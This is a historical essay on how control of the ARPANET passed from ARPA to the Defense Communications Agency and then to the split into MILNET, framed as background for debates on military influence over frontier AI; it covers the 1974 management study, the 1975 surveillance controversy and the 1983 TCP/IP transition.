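# How military-originated networks passed to civilian control, and what frontier AI governance can learn

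## The networks, the agencies and what civilian control means

The internet grew out of the ARPANET, a computer network that the United States Defense Department began building in 1969. The department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, called DARPA for most of the time since 1972) paid for the network so that computer scientists at universities and laboratories could use one another's machines. Between 1975 and 2016, control over the ARPANET and what replaced it changed hands in six steps. The new holders included government agencies and companies, and the last was a private nonprofit organization. This history bears on a current argument about how much say the Defense Department should have over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them.

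### How the networks work

Older telephone systems held a line open between two callers throughout a call, even when nobody was speaking. In packet switching, the sending side splits a message into small blocks of data called packets, labels each with its destination, and sends them over lines that also carry other people's packets. The receiving side reassembles the message. This lets many more people share a line, and packets can take another path when a line or switch fails.

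*A History of the ARPANET* (1981), written for ARPA by Bolt Beranek and Newman, the company that built the network, describes the ARPANET's version in detail. Each site had a small switching computer, the Interface Message Processor (IMP), next to its own large computer, called the host. The host sent its IMP a message of up to about 8,000 bits, which the IMP cut into packets of about 1,000 bits. The IMP attached a checksum (a number calculated from the contents) to each packet and sent it to a neighboring IMP, which redid the calculation. If the two numbers matched, the neighbor sent back an acknowledgment. Otherwise it sent nothing, and the first IMP tried again. Every IMP also kept a table of the best outgoing line and likely delay to each of the others, and regularly traded estimates with its neighbors, so traffic moved around a broken line without anyone directing it.

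In the early plan, the large computers would have called each other by telephone, without IMPs. At a planning meeting in 1967, Wes Clark of Washington University proposed the IMPs. They added the cost of another computer at every site, but the hosts, which came from many manufacturers, then needed very little information about the network, and one contractor could change all of it without touching them. As a result, whoever ran the IMPs ran the network, no matter who owned the hosts.

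A backbone is the set of long-distance lines and switches that connect smaller networks to each other. The Defense Communications Agency (DCA), which ran military communications and had taken over the ARPANET in 1975, defined the ARPANET's backbone in its *ARPANET Information Brochure* (1978) as the IMPs, the leased lines between them and the control center that monitored them. This definition excludes the users' own computers and terminals.

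By 1973 ARPA's researchers had developed packet networks that ran over radio and satellite, but these could not exchange traffic with the ARPANET. Robert Kahn of ARPA and Vinton Cerf, then at Stanford University, worked out a common set of rules, or protocol, and published it in 1974. It later became two protocols, the Transmission Control Protocol and the Internet Protocol, together called TCP/IP. The Internet Protocol moves each packet from one network to the next until it reaches its address. The Transmission Control Protocol runs on the two computers at the ends, where it checks that everything has arrived, puts it in order and has missing pieces sent again. Any network that can carry these packets can join, whatever its design. The ARPANET switched to TCP/IP in January 1983, when, according to the National Research Council's *Federal Networking* (1994), the internet had only a few hundred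 computers.

In a recent reading of the company's history, the French network engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer cautions against picturing the ARPANET as a small internet (Bortzmeyer (2026), in *A history of the Arpanet*). The ARPANET had one manager at a time, but the internet is a collection of networks with separate owners, so no one could ever have handed over the whole internet.

An internet address is a number that belongs to one connection, and part of that number identifies the network. Routers, the switches that replaced the IMPs, keep tables of where to send packets for each network. A machine gets no packets if its network is missing from those tables. Two machines with the same address would get each other's packets, so somebody has to keep a central record of who holds which numbers.

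A domain name, such as example.org, is a label that people can remember in place of its numerical address. The domain name system finds the address in steps. A computer first finds out which servers keep the records for .org, then queries them about example.org. The lookups start from the root zone, the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .uk. Anyone who can edit the root zone can add or remove a top-level domain for every user whose computer relies on that list.

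### Who paid, who built it and who used it

The money came from ARPA's computer research branch, the Information Processing Techniques Office. In July 1968 the office invited companies to bid on building the IMPs and received twelve proposals. The contract went to Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a consulting firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that had started out in acoustics. BBN began work on January 2, 1969, and bought the underlying hardware from Honeywell.

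Other organizations did other parts of the work. A Defense Department leasing office rented the lines, most of them from AT&T. The Network Analysis Corporation worked out which sites to link. The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) measured the network's performance, and the Stanford Research Institute kept the directory of users and documents. The Network Working Group, an informal group of people from the connected sites, developed the protocols, or rules, for communication between hosts. ARPA encouraged the group without giving it much structure, and over time the group became a semi-official body for approving protocols.

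UCLA received the first IMP in September 1969, and the first message went from there to the Stanford Research Institute on October 29, according to DARPA's short history, *ARPANET*. The University of California, Santa Barbara and the University of Utah completed the original four sites. By July 1975 the network had 57 nodes and reached Hawaii, London and Norway.

The first users were researchers whom ARPA already supported, and several of the network's builders recall in the Air & Space Forces Association's *In the Beginning, There Was Arpanet* (1997) that not all of them wanted it. ARPA wanted academics to use computers on other campuses, but many would have preferred a new computer of their own. In the fall of 1971, traffic was barely 2 percent of what the lines could carry. Electronic mail, which the planners had not foreseen, did much to increase traffic, and Bolt Beranek and Newman called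 its popularity the largest surprise of the program.

### Why the Defense Department wanted it

ARPA's stated reason at the time was cost. Every computer center wrote its own programs and built its own data files because it could not use anybody else's, and ARPA estimated in fiscal year 1969 that this duplication more than doubled what the country spent on creating and maintaining software. Robert Taylor, who headed the Information Processing Techniques Office in 1966, saw the problem in the room next to his office, where three terminals connected to three distant computers, each with its own commands and login. On the Internet Hall of Fame website, Charles Herzfeld, ARPA's director at the time, recalls telling the Pentagon, "I want every investigator to have a console at their desk."

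Service personnel trained on one manufacturer's machine often had to retrain on another's, and bases kept separate copies of files they could have shared. The ARPANET plan named military command centers among the expected adopters of the technology. Taylor's office dated from 1962, when the Kennedy administration was pressing for better command and control, meaning better ways for commanders to get information and give orders.

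Many people have heard a different explanation, that the network was built to survive a nuclear war. This comes from the work of Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, who used Air Force money in the early 1960s to design a communications system with no central point for an enemy to destroy. His design cut messages into blocks, much as packet switching does. RAND proposed building it in 1965, and the Air Force backed the idea, but AT&T thought it could not work. DCA would have had to carry out the project, but Baran and some senior defense officials doubted that it had the technical competence, and the project died. DCA took over the ARPANET ten years later.

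Historians disagree over how much of Baran's purpose passed into the ARPANET, according to the review essay in the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Wizards, Bureaucrats, Warriors & Hackers*. Katie Hafner and Matthew Lyon, in a popular history that BBN suggested and helped to fund, insist that the ARPANET "had nothing to do with supporting or surviving war." Arthur Norberg and Judy O'Neill, whose study began as a Defense Department contract, find military command and control behind all of ARPA's computer research. Both pairs had sponsors who might have welcomed their conclusions. Lawrence Roberts, who managed the ARPANET project, said that on reading Baran's reports in 1967 "suddenly I learned how to route packets," so Hafner and Lyon's denial is too strong if it covers the design as well as the motive. The best reading is that Baran's work supplied engineering ideas, while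 the case for funding the network rested on sharing computers, with military uses to follow. Janet Abbate, a historian of computing, also attributes both research and military motives to the designers (Abbate, in *Government, Business, and the Making of the Internet*).

### What the usual story gets wrong

The military paid for the ARPANET, but the people who built it worked mostly at universities and private firms and answered mostly to civilian officials. Severo Ornstein, one of BBN's hardware designers, used to joke about going to the Pentagon and pinning a "Resistance" button on a colonel's jacket. ARPA kept the whole project unclassified and did not impose elaborate access controls. Researchers published freely on it, and a bibliography that ARPA commissioned in 1975 listed 561 documents.

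The "gave it away" half of the claim is weaker. The first change of management, in July 1975, moved the ARPANET closer to the armed forces, from ARPA, a research agency, to DCA, which ran military communications. ARPA had originally planned for a common carrier, such as a telephone company, to take over management, and the transfer to DCA followed a 1974 study of the options. Fifteen years after the transfer, the ARPANET shut down without passing to a new owner.

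Some of what the Defense Department had paid for reached civilians without any transfer. Companies could obtain the ARPANET software because it was in the public domain, and Roberts became president of Telenet, one of the first firms to sell packet-switched service to the public. The department adopted TCP/IP for its own use in 1980 and released it publicly so that anyone could write software to the same standard. In 1989 the Internet Activities Board, which oversaw the internet's technical development, described the internet in *Ethics and the Internet* as a collection of networks that drew on the resources of government, industry and universities.

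### Four kinds of control

In this history, "civilian control" means control by a body outside the Defense Department, which may be another agency, a company or a nonprofit. ARPA's control was not civilian in this sense, because its officials, though mostly civilians, worked for the Defense Department. Control also includes several powers, which different bodies can hold at the same time.

Before 1975, ARPA paid for the ARPANET and let its contractors use it for free. Bolt Beranek and Newman thought free use was one reason the network succeeded, because people could experiment without first having to justify the expense.

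Operation means running the network day to day. BBN did this from its control center, where staff could load new software into every IMP in an hour or two. ARPA did not supervise the work daily, and BBN kept the job when DCA took over.

Rules of use determine who may use a network and for what. In 1978, Defense Communications Agency policy allowed only official US government business on the ARPANET. A company or university needed a government agency to sponsor it, and the sponsor had to show that no adequate commercial service was available.

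Final authority is the power to approve or veto changes. On the early ARPANET, ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office held it and decided who could join. The Defense Communications Agency (DCA) later had the same power over new users, and by the time of its *ARPANET Information Brochure* (1980) it also reserved the right to cut off a host if the sponsor did not correct an abuse within a reasonable time.

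In 1978 the agencies that used the IMPs owned them, but DCA controlled each machine once it was on the network.

### The six transfers

A transfer occurs when one or more of these four kinds of control pass from one body to another. The table below includes four more names. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is a civilian agency that funds research, and NSFNET was the backbone it paid for from 1985 to 1995. ICANN is the private nonprofit that has coordinated names and addresses since 1998, and the NTIA is the Commerce Department agency that held the government's contract with it.

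Published dates for the ARPANET's split and shutdown differ. The Air & Space Forces Association puts the split in 1984, and the National Research Council puts the shutdown in 1989. DARPA gives 1990 for the shutdown in its text and 1989 in its timeline. The table uses 1983 for the split and 1990 for the shutdown, which the Air & Space Forces Association dates to June 1 of that year.

| Date | What changed | From | To |
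|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Management of the ARPANET | ARPA | DCA |
| 1983 and 1990 | Military sites moved to their own network, MILNET (1983); the rest of the ARPANET shut down (1990) | The ARPANET, under the Defense Department | MILNET for military users; NSFNET and other networks for researchers |
| 1993 | Registration of civilian domain names | A Defense Department contractor | Network Solutions, a company, under an agreement with NSF |
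| 1995 | The public backbone, NSFNET | NSF | Commercial backbones |
| 1998 | Coordination of names and addresses | US government contractors | ICANN |
| 2016 | Oversight of the internet's central records of names and addresses | NTIA | ICANN and its international community |

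## From research agency to military operator, 1971 to 1975

By 1971 the ARPANET's success had created a legal problem for ARPA. Lawrence Roberts, who managed the project, realized that year that the agency had no legal authority to operate a communications network, according to "Networking", a chapter of James Pelkey's online *History of Computer Communications*. ARPA's charter made it a research agency, so it could buy communications services for its own research but could not supply them to everyone who wanted them. A Defense Department directive of March 1972 made this limit more explicit by confining the agency to research and development on advanced projects.

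Roberts began looking for a new owner, ideally a private one, that would still give the military priority use of the network. The search lasted four years and ended with the network's transfer to DCA, another Defense Department agency.

### Why ARPA wanted to let go

The network had also become hard to experiment on because people at the connected sites now relied on it. *ARPANET Management Study* (Baran, Caulkins and colleagues, 1974), a report that ARPA commissioned, gives an example. In late 1971 serious problems appeared in flow control, the part of the IMPs' software that keeps senders from overloading the network. BBN wrote a replacement and by mid-1972 had tested it at length on three or four machines in its laboratory, but it failed in unexpected ways on the live network. BBN could try installing it only on Tuesday mornings and needed about two and a half months to get a version stable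 enough for daily use. Even then bugs turned up, and at one point collecting statistics crashed the network.

The network also took up a small office's time. Whenever a project at one site needed computing time at another, ARPA staff had to decide on the request and authorize the money, and no two requests were alike. ARPA had already delegated much of the administration, but it still had to coordinate the organizations doing it. Besides BBN and the Stanford Research Institute, these included an Air Force laboratory in Florida, which handled general management, and the MITRE Corporation, which helped new sites connect.

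Money was a lesser reason for a transfer. Over four years ARPA had spent an estimated $3.5 million on IMPs, or about $10 million including host connections and management, out of $833 million in total spending. Baran and colleagues did not expect a transfer to reduce ARPA's immediate costs.

Meanwhile more people wanted to join. Some computer center directors hoped to sell spare machine time, and other groups simply wanted cheap, stable communications across the country. ARPA let some in by giving them research contracts, took payments from other government agencies for their connections, and turned many away. The History of Computer Communications gives these counts of nodes, meaning sites with an IMP, by type of user:

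| Date | All nodes | Universities | Government contractors | Government agencies | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1969 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| June 1970 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| December 1970 | 13 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| September 1971 | 18 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| March 1972 | 23 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| August 1972 | 29 | 10 | 5 | 12 | 2 |
| September 1973 | 40 | 12 | 6 | 17 | 5 |
| June 1974 | 46 | 14 | 7 | 20 | 5 |

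The ARPANET doubled in size between March 1972 and June 1974, and government agencies, most of them military, accounted for 15 of the 23 new nodes. It was mainly a university network when Roberts started looking for a buyer, but by the time ARPA had to decide, government agencies were its largest group of users.

### AT&T, BBN and Telenet

Roberts went to AT&T, which already leased ARPA most of the lines. Accounts differ on exactly what he offered. In a 1978 article, Roberts wrote that ARPA had asked AT&T whether it was interested in "taking over part of the ARPANET" and selling a public packet-switched service, and that AT&T declined. A Usenet user, eagle!wdr (1981), quoted the passage in *What if?* and mocked the company's foresight.

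Roberts gave a fuller version in an interview that Alex McKenzie, who worked at BBN from 1967 to 1996, quoted on an internet history mailing list in 2019. He said AT&T's Washington division liked the idea because the leased lines were earning it good money, and Bell Labs, the company's research arm, set up a huge committee. AT&T never replied, and Roberts learned later that Bell Labs had found the network incompatible with the company's plans. Vinton Cerf replied on the same list that, as far as he knew, nobody had approached AT&T to take over the ARPANET. He said ARPA had invited the company to take part and it had declined (Cerf (2019), in *New journal article on IMPs, modems and gateways*).

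Roberts is the better witness because he made the approach, while Cerf was a university researcher at the time and hedged his recollection. The two accounts also differ less than they appear to, since someone who heard secondhand about an offer to take over part of a network and sell service on it could easily have understood it as an invitation to participate.

AT&T may have been reluctant even before the offer. In the same exchange, the communications scholar Fenwick McKelvey described a note on an October 1970 panel discussion where AT&T's objection came up. The objection was that ARPANET data passed through IMPs in a third party's possession, while a telephone carrier was responsible for the security of what it transmitted. McKelvey never found anything to corroborate the note.

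BBN was the other obvious candidate, since it had built the network and ran it. But its managers saw the company as a government contractor that might one day sell products, and they did not want to operate a communications service. That would have meant dealing with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated telephone companies. When Roberts pressed them in late 1971, they formed a committee to study the matter, mainly to look responsive.

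Three BBN employees, Lee Talbert, Ralph Alter and Stephen Russell, lost patience and left, founding Packet Communications in July 1972. They believed that the public had paid for the ARPANET's technology and that anyone should be free to use it. Their departure pushed BBN to act, and it recruited Roberts to run Telenet, its subsidiary for selling packet-switched service.

The History of Computer Communications dates Roberts's resignation from ARPA to October 1, 1972, which is probably a year too early. ARPA's contract for a study of the network's future took effect on April 30, 1973, and Baran and colleagues describe Roberts helping to narrow the study's scope. He had suggested an outside study partly to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, since he would be joining a company that might want the network. Because he helped choose the study's questions, the precaution only partly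 worked.

The FCC approved both companies as regulated carriers, although each planned to lease its lines from AT&T, an existing carrier. Packet Communications never raised enough capital to stay in business. Telenet went public in December 1977, and General Telephone, the second-largest telephone company, bought it in 1979 for about $58 million.

### The 1974 study

Roberts's first choice for the study was RAND, which turned to Paul Baran, a former RAND engineer whose own packet network, designed in the 1960s, was never built. But the 1972 directive had capped how much Defense Department money one research organization could receive in a year, and RAND had reached the cap. Baran instead set up a company, Cabledata Associates, to do the work under a $118,965 contract, with Cerf as project scientist. The report came out in January 1974, with about 30 pages of main text and several hundred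 pages of appendices.

Baran and colleagues advised ARPA to keep full ownership of whatever it needed for experiments and to give up the rest in stages. They thought ARPA and other agencies should get the extra capacity they would need from commercial companies, not from an ever-larger ARPANET. They also wanted every packet network in the country built to connect to the others, with access for all users on fair terms.

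They argued against selling the whole network to one bidder, because the sale would turn ARPA's money into venture capital for a single company and might tie that company to old technology. Their sixth recommendation was that the transfer not create a monopoly on packet switching for any potential bidder. The network also had limited value to a buyer. It had no nodes in New York, Chicago or Texas, where many commercial customers were, and its IMPs used a ten-year-old computer design. A buyer would gain momentum more than assets. ARPA should expect to pay more for commercial service than it was already paying, partly because some of the ARPANET's costs were hidden in other budgets.

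In place of a sale they proposed a consortium, a nonprofit body that any company, civilian agency or military organization with a packet network could join, even if the network had only two switches. ARPA would help to found it and then fade out. Three functions mattered to them more than the name or legal form:

- A clearinghouse would move payments between members. If one member's packets crossed another's switches, the first would owe a fixed charge per packet.
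- The consortium would create common standards and enforce them. A company would hesitate to promise its customers good service if their traffic also depended on a network it did not control, and Baran and colleagues thought that without enforceable standards the networks might never connect.
- Entry would stay free and open, so that the members could not turn into a closed group that the government would then have to regulate.

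The study ended with a plan for a trial in which private owners would take over some IMPs for twelve months. ARPA would make the transfer final only if the results were good. A switch could be out of service for at most 5 percent of the time, and every hour of unplanned failure outside the nightly maintenance window would count as ten. About 44 hours of such failures in a year would use up the whole allowance. An interruption of three minutes or less would count as half an hour. Owners would have to send signed reliability reports to every active site each month and accept connections from other networks that met the standards. If they fell short, ARPA could take the equipment back and charge a penalty.

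Baran and colleagues described the idea as a way to "guarantee a supply of milk without owning the cow." ARPA would sell the network cheaply to an operator who knew how to run it, and would want it back if the service was poor.

The plan was careful, and its return clause dealt with a risk that a simple sale would have ignored. But it needed other firms to join and pay for an organization that did not exist, and two of the most likely members, Telenet and Packet Communications, were already setting up on their own. The History of Computer Communications argues that the proposal was already out of date when it arrived. Baran and colleagues had seen the difficulty and wrote that the transfer should not depend on the cooperative.

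### Why the network went to DCA

Cerf recalls that ARPA rejected the plan to distribute ownership and handed control to DCA. Another year of meetings about the alternatives followed the study, but neither Cerf nor the History of Computer Communications explains how ARPA weighed them.

DCA was probably the only candidate that could take over the whole network at once. AT&T had declined to take it, BBN did not want to operate it, and the consortium was still only a proposal. The growing number of military users had also led to national security arguments against private ownership. Because DCA already ran the Defense Department's communications, ARPA could hand over the ARPANET by agreement within the department, without bidding, a sale or a new institution.

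Under the agreement, according to Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), DCA was to run the network for three years, and longer if necessary until an equivalent service became available. ARPA and DCA signed a memorandum and finished a detailed transition plan by June 1975. DCA took over on July 1, and ARPA helped until the end of December. DCA was to hire BBN, the Stanford Research Institute and the Network Analysis Corporation to continue their existing work, and could replace them later.

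### The Army's surveillance files

The ARPANET had its first national scandal in the weeks before the handover. On June 2, 1975, NBC correspondent Ford Rowan reported that the military was using a secret computer network to share files on American protesters with other agencies. *Surveillance Valley* (Levine 2021), a critical history first published in 2018, reprints much of Rowan's broadcasts.

The files did exist. In 1970 Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence officer, revealed that the Army was watching political groups across the country. Senator Sam Ervin held hearings on the surveillance in 1971, and the Army promised to destroy the files. In June 1975 Ervin told The Michigan Daily, a student newspaper, that agents mostly photographed people at rallies, tried to identify them, and then began collecting information about them, including their political views and sometimes their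 finances.

Rowan's new claim was that copies had survived and had traveled by computer. According to his sources, some of the files were on a National Security Agency (NSA) computer in January 1972, and a Defense Department network carried them to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and on to an Army research center at Natick, Massachusetts. Rowan had four sources with knowledge of the incident (Gade, 2018, *Yasha Levine's Surveillance Valley*). Only one, an MIT technician named Richard Ferguson, spoke publicly. He told NBC that he had seen how the data was organized, with entries for a person's name, occupation and politics, and that MIT had fired him for objecting.

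Part of NBC's story soon weakened. The network had listed more than 20 universities, including Michigan, as taking part. Michigan's computing center denied any official link to the ARPANET, and Rowan then explained that the university was only a listed user and had stored nothing (The Michigan Daily, 1975). Nelson Navarree, who helped run a separate network at Michigan, thought it would be absurd to use the ARPANET for secret work because anyone could dial into it from home.

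David Cooke, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, denied the report to a House subcommittee on June 3 and said the government had destroyed its files. According to The Michigan Daily's *Computer expert says network couldn't store, secret records* (1975), an aide to Representative Bella Abzug recalled that Cooke admitted under questioning that before 1971 the department had sent information through agencies and universities, and that the agencies might still have their copies. This account relies on the aide's memory and does not mention the ARPANET.

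Two Senate subcommittees held joint hearings on the question on June 23 and September 9 and 10 (US Senate, *Surveillance technology*, 1975). Senator John Tunney of California led the questioning. Cooke testified that officials at MIT and ARPA said nobody had authorized any transmission of the Army's data over the ARPANET, and that "they have no evidence it ever occurred." He added that the network was entirely unclassified and that neither the White House nor any intelligence agency had a computer on it.

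Levine thinks Cooke was misinformed or stretching the truth, and he has a case on the general point. ARPA's director, Stephen Lukasik, told the Senate in 1971 that the network could carry classified data if the sender encrypted it. Levine also writes that the NSA and the armed services had connections to the ARPANET by 1975. Cerf, replying to questions about the book, confirmed that there was encryption equipment that could send traffic classified at least top secret across the network (Cerf (2018), in *Yasha Levine's Surveillance Valley*). An unclassified network could therefore carry secret material, and Cooke's description did not rule that out.

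The specific claim that the ARPANET was used to monitor domestic politics is harder to support. Levine concludes that there was "no doubt" about it, citing Rowan's anonymous sources and later reporters who, he says, verified the story. But the only named witness described what was in the files, which does not establish how they reached MIT. Bill Ricker, who was not there at the time, pointed out in the same discussion that a courier carrying tapes on the train from Washington to Boston would probably have been faster and more reliable. Jack Haverty, then on the staff of an MIT computer laboratory, was also skeptical, remarking that if people could imagine a way to connect systems, some became convinced that somebody had done it (Haverty (2018), in *Yasha Levine's Surveillance Valley*).

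The journalist Tad Szulc looked into the scandal for the Washington Monthly in December 1975 and found no evidence that ARPA had devised the network for domestic intelligence, in a passage quoted by the R Street Institute's *Washington Monthly was warning about domestic digital surveillance…40 years ago*. The Army surveillance program is well documented. The report that copies of its files reached MIT is plausible but thinly sourced, and there is no public proof that they were sent over ARPANET. The scandal did not cause the transfer, which ARPA and DCA had been negotiating since long before the broadcast.

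### The rules DCA set

The Defense Communications Agency (DCA) sent users its terms by network mail on September 26, 1975, in *ARPANET Management Transition* (1975). For fiscal year 1976, DCA charged $4,900 a month for each IMP or TIP, plus 1 percent for overhead. (A TIP, or Terminal Interface Processor, was an IMP that people could also reach directly from a terminal, without a host computer.) The charge came to about $59,400 a year for each node, starting July 1. With the 57 nodes the network had that month, the yearly total would have been about $3.4 million.

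The government sponsor, not the contractor at the site, received the bill, so ARPA paid for all the nodes it sponsored. A researcher on an ARPA contract would have noticed little difference. The change was larger for the agencies, because ARPA had paid almost all the cost since 1968 and now each sponsor paid its share through a fund that DCA managed.

The memo already contained the rules that DCA was still applying in 1978. The network was for official government business only, and outsiders needed a federal sponsor and had to show that no commercial service would meet their needs. Companies and universities also had to be working under contract in support of the government. Defense Department users applied through the department's normal channels for approving communications, and DCA considered other federal agencies case by case. Foreign organizations could not connect directly, but an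 authorized user could give them access through its own facilities after coordinating with DCA. DCA promised to answer requests within thirty days.

The commercial test gave firms like Telenet some protection from a government competitor. It was also close to the aims of Baran and colleagues, who had wanted private suppliers to meet new demand and the ARPANET to stop growing without limit. Another rule barred any use that broke information privacy laws, and a sponsor applying for an outsider had to state that the proposed use would comply with them. DCA gave no reason for the rule and did not mention the Army's files.

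DCA claimed direction of the backbone and required users to follow its management instructions. It also set up a sponsors' group, which first met on October 21, 1975, to discuss changes to the network. Users took part only through their sponsors. DCA now set the rules of use and held final authority, while the sponsors shared the costs and BBN still ran the control center. Researchers and military users continued to share the network until DCA separated them in 1983.

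## Splitting off the military users and retiring the ARPANET, 1983 to 1990

By July 1980 DCA had been running the ARPANET for five years, and the network had grown from 57 nodes to more than 66, with an estimated four to five thousand users. That month Joseph Haughney, the Air Force major who managed the ARPANET for DCA, started the *ARPANET Newsletter* to tell the sites about upcoming changes. Haughney (1980) wrote that the network had been loosely managed in its early years and now needed more control "to prevent waste and misuse."

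The Defense Department used the ARPANET's technology to build a separate military network and moved its operational users there. This left researchers with a smaller ARPANET, which ARPA could close once they had another network to use.

### Unauthorized users

The weak point was the TIP, the kind of switch that people could dial into from a terminal. The network had no login, so anyone with a TIP's telephone number could get on. Only the host computers checked who was calling. Cheap home computers made this worse, and in March 1981 Haughney complained of more probing by "computer freaks." DCA had the sites change their dial-in numbers every year and told users not to share them, even with coworkers or relatives.

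ARPA also hired BBN to design a login system for the TIPs. Permission to use the network would pass from the sponsoring agency to the official in charge of a contract, then to the contractor and finally to each user, and would lapse when the contract ended. Some users objected, and Haughney replied that the plan was a compromise between the almost open access they had and the full billing and access controls of a commercial network. DCA had considered charging by the packet or by connection time, but decided that this would cost too much to administer.

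In September 1981 DCA repeated its rules on who could use the ARPANET and again threatened to disconnect hosts with weak controls, which Haughney called "a club of last resort." A chain letter spread over the network the following February. Haughney's successor, Major Glynn Parker, reported that some users had already lost access because of it and warned that whole facilities could lose access too.

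The incidents that DCA reported to users were mostly nuisances, and none involved military secrets. But the same rules had to serve both research groups, which were used to sharing freely, and military offices, which needed a dependable service without strangers on it.

### A military copy of the ARPANET

DCA had never planned to keep the military users on the ARPANET. In 1975 the Pentagon told them to design their systems so that they could later switch to AUTODIN II, a separate military data network, and put off deciding the ARPANET's future. In 1980 Haughney still expected to start moving some of these users in 1983.

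AUTODIN II never went into service. A task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Defense Department, recommended dropping it, and the deputy secretary of defense canceled it on April 2, 1982, according to the board's *Final Report of the DSB Task Force on AUTODIN II* (1982). The replacement was the Defense Data Network, a group of military networks that used ARPANET technology. The network's first plan, from January 1982, was titled the ARPANET Replica Plan.

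Richard DeLauer, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, gave the main orders on March 10, 1983. All of the department's computer systems that needed long-distance data links had to use the new network unless his staff granted an exception (DeLauer (1983), in *Defense Data Network (DDN) Implementation*). The network would have a classified segment and an unclassified one called MILNET, which DCA was to create by dividing the ARPANET in two "as quickly as possible."

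### The compulsory move to TCP/IP

The ARPANET's original protocol, the Network Control Program (NCP), worked only within a single network, so every site had to move to TCP/IP before DCA could divide the ARPANET. DCA gave them until January 1, 1983. Each site had to find its own money and programmers.

DCA could enforce the deadline because it controlled the IMPs, which could reject any message in the old format. Shortly before the first test of this, the Network Information Center, which kept the network's directory at the Stanford Research Institute, told anyone without TCP/IP that "the end of the world is near!" DCA ran the first test for four hours on October 1, 1982, and then tested for full days on November 15, December 13 and December 14. Hosts that still depended on NCP could not use the network during the tests.

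The change took place on schedule, with exceptions. Colonel Heidi Heiden of the Army, who ran the Defense Data Network program, let sites ask for more time if they justified the request, gave a date for converting and listed the computers they needed to reach. By January 13 about forty machines had permission to keep using NCP. Some belonged to MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and one belonged to the Network Information Center. Most had until February 1, and the last fixed deadlines fell on May 1. Meanwhile the University of Delaware forwarded mail between the converted and unconverted machines.

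### How the split happened

In a March 30 letter in *DoD Network Newsletter No. 23*, Heiden (1983) announced that MILNET would exist from April 4 and that DCA would take responsibility for the switches joining it. Heiden's reasons for separating the networks were to give military computers better protection along with reliable service, and to return the ARPANET to "its original purpose as a small experimental research network."

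Under DeLauer's orders, computer systems of the armed services and defense agencies that were already on the ARPANET, or due to join it, went to MILNET. The sites doing computer network research stayed on the network that kept the ARPANET name. The Network Information Center, which served both groups, was connected to both networks.

Physically separating the two networks would take time, because telephone companies needed more than a year to supply some of the new lines. DCA therefore divided the network in software first, as the Network Information Center's *DDN Newsletter No. 27* (1983) explained to users. From October 4, the IMPs would assign every host to one of two groups and block direct traffic between the groups. MILNET hosts would get new addresses under a different network number. The two groups would still share lines and switches, but users would see them as separate networks.

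Gateways, computers attached to both networks, forwarded packets between the ARPANET and MILNET. DCA called these gateways mail bridges because they let all electronic mail through. Heiden had announced four, and the July plan had five. DCA had to approve other uses, such as copying files or logging in to a distant machine, for each pair of hosts. The rules favored the military side. DeLauer wanted authorized MILNET users to have full access to the ARPANET, but ARPANET users would not have full access to MILNET. Military sites that wanted more isolation could join a closed group that exchanged only mail with everyone else. Because DCA ran the bridges, it could shut them and cut MILNET off without stopping traffic inside either network.

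To spread the load, each host had an assigned bridge. If a host sent a packet to the wrong one, the bridge sent back a message naming the right one, and the host was supposed to switch. In August BBN tested whether hosts could do this, using its own internal network as a stand-in for MILNET. The Network Information Center's *DDN Newsletter No. 30* (1983) gave the results for 190 hosts:

| Result | Hosts |
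|---|---|
| Passed every test | 98 |
| Reached another network but mishandled the message about switching | 28 |
| Reached only hosts on their own network | 23 |
| Failed even the simplest test within the ARPANET | 41 |

Some of the failures may have been machines that were switched off. Even so, with five weeks to go, up to a third of the hosts could not have reached a computer on the other side. DCA granted no extensions this time, because no setting in the IMPs could make up for faulty software on a host. But it reduced the risk by postponing the bridges' access controls until February 1, 1984, so that users would not face two changes at once, according to the Network Information Center's *DDN Newsletter No. 28* (1983).

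The split went ahead on October 4, and NetForecast's *fortieth anniversary of an internet milestone* includes a photograph of Heiden and three BBN staff members in the control center that day. Skinner (2023), in *Hauben, R. (1998). A study of the ARPANET TCP/IP Digest*, recalls that the split caused routing problems for Mike Muuss, who worked at an Army research laboratory, and that these also disrupted email. On January 17, 1984, MILNET began requiring dial-in users to log in, at first with one shared password so that they could get used to it (Network Information Center's *TAC Login Operational January 17, 1984 with Universal Password* (1984)). Individual access codes were to follow a month later.

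Engineers finished the physical separation in September 1984, according to the 1985 edition of the Defense Communications Agency's brochure. That is probably why some accounts, including *The ARPANET and the DARPA Internet* (Perry, Blumenthal and Hinden, 1988), date the split to 1984. October 1983 is the better date for the change in control, because from then on the two groups of users had separate networks with separate rules.

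### Who paid and who decided

After the split, ARPA regained some of the control it had given up in 1975. By the end of 1985 it paid the ARPANET's running costs, set policy for the network and approved new sites. DCA still operated the network through its contractors and issued general guidelines for all the defense networks. ARPA ended up with more say than DeLauer had intended. He had planned for a committee of sponsors and DCA's program manager to set policy, with a chair chosen by ARPA's director.

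ARPA used that authority to narrow the ARPANET's purpose to networking experiments and government-sponsored computer science research at universities. Military users with routine traffic had to use the Defense Data Network, and others had to use commercial services such as Telenet. The rules also banned using the network for private gain, including advertising and recruiting.

DCA's part in keeping the ARPANET running gets less attention than ARPA's part in inventing it. Fidler and Russell's *Financial and Administrative Infrastructure for the Early Internet* (2018) disputes the usual picture of DCA as a conservative enemy of innovation. It argues that the ARPANET could not have functioned without the financial and administrative systems DCA maintained.

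DCA's own documents show what this work involved. Each year, according to the Defense Communications Agency's 1980 brochure, it estimated the cost of running the backbone and divided it by the number of switches:

annual charge per switch = estimated annual running cost ÷ number of IMPs and TIPs

By fiscal year 1980 the basic charge had risen from $4,900 a month to $5,400. A separate defense office handled the leases and paid the bills. DCA had to give AT&T forecasts of demand because AT&T needed twelve to eighteen months to supply a fast line. In 1981 local staff at some sites turned away telephone installers because they had not understood DCA's order forms, and Haughney had to ask them to stop.

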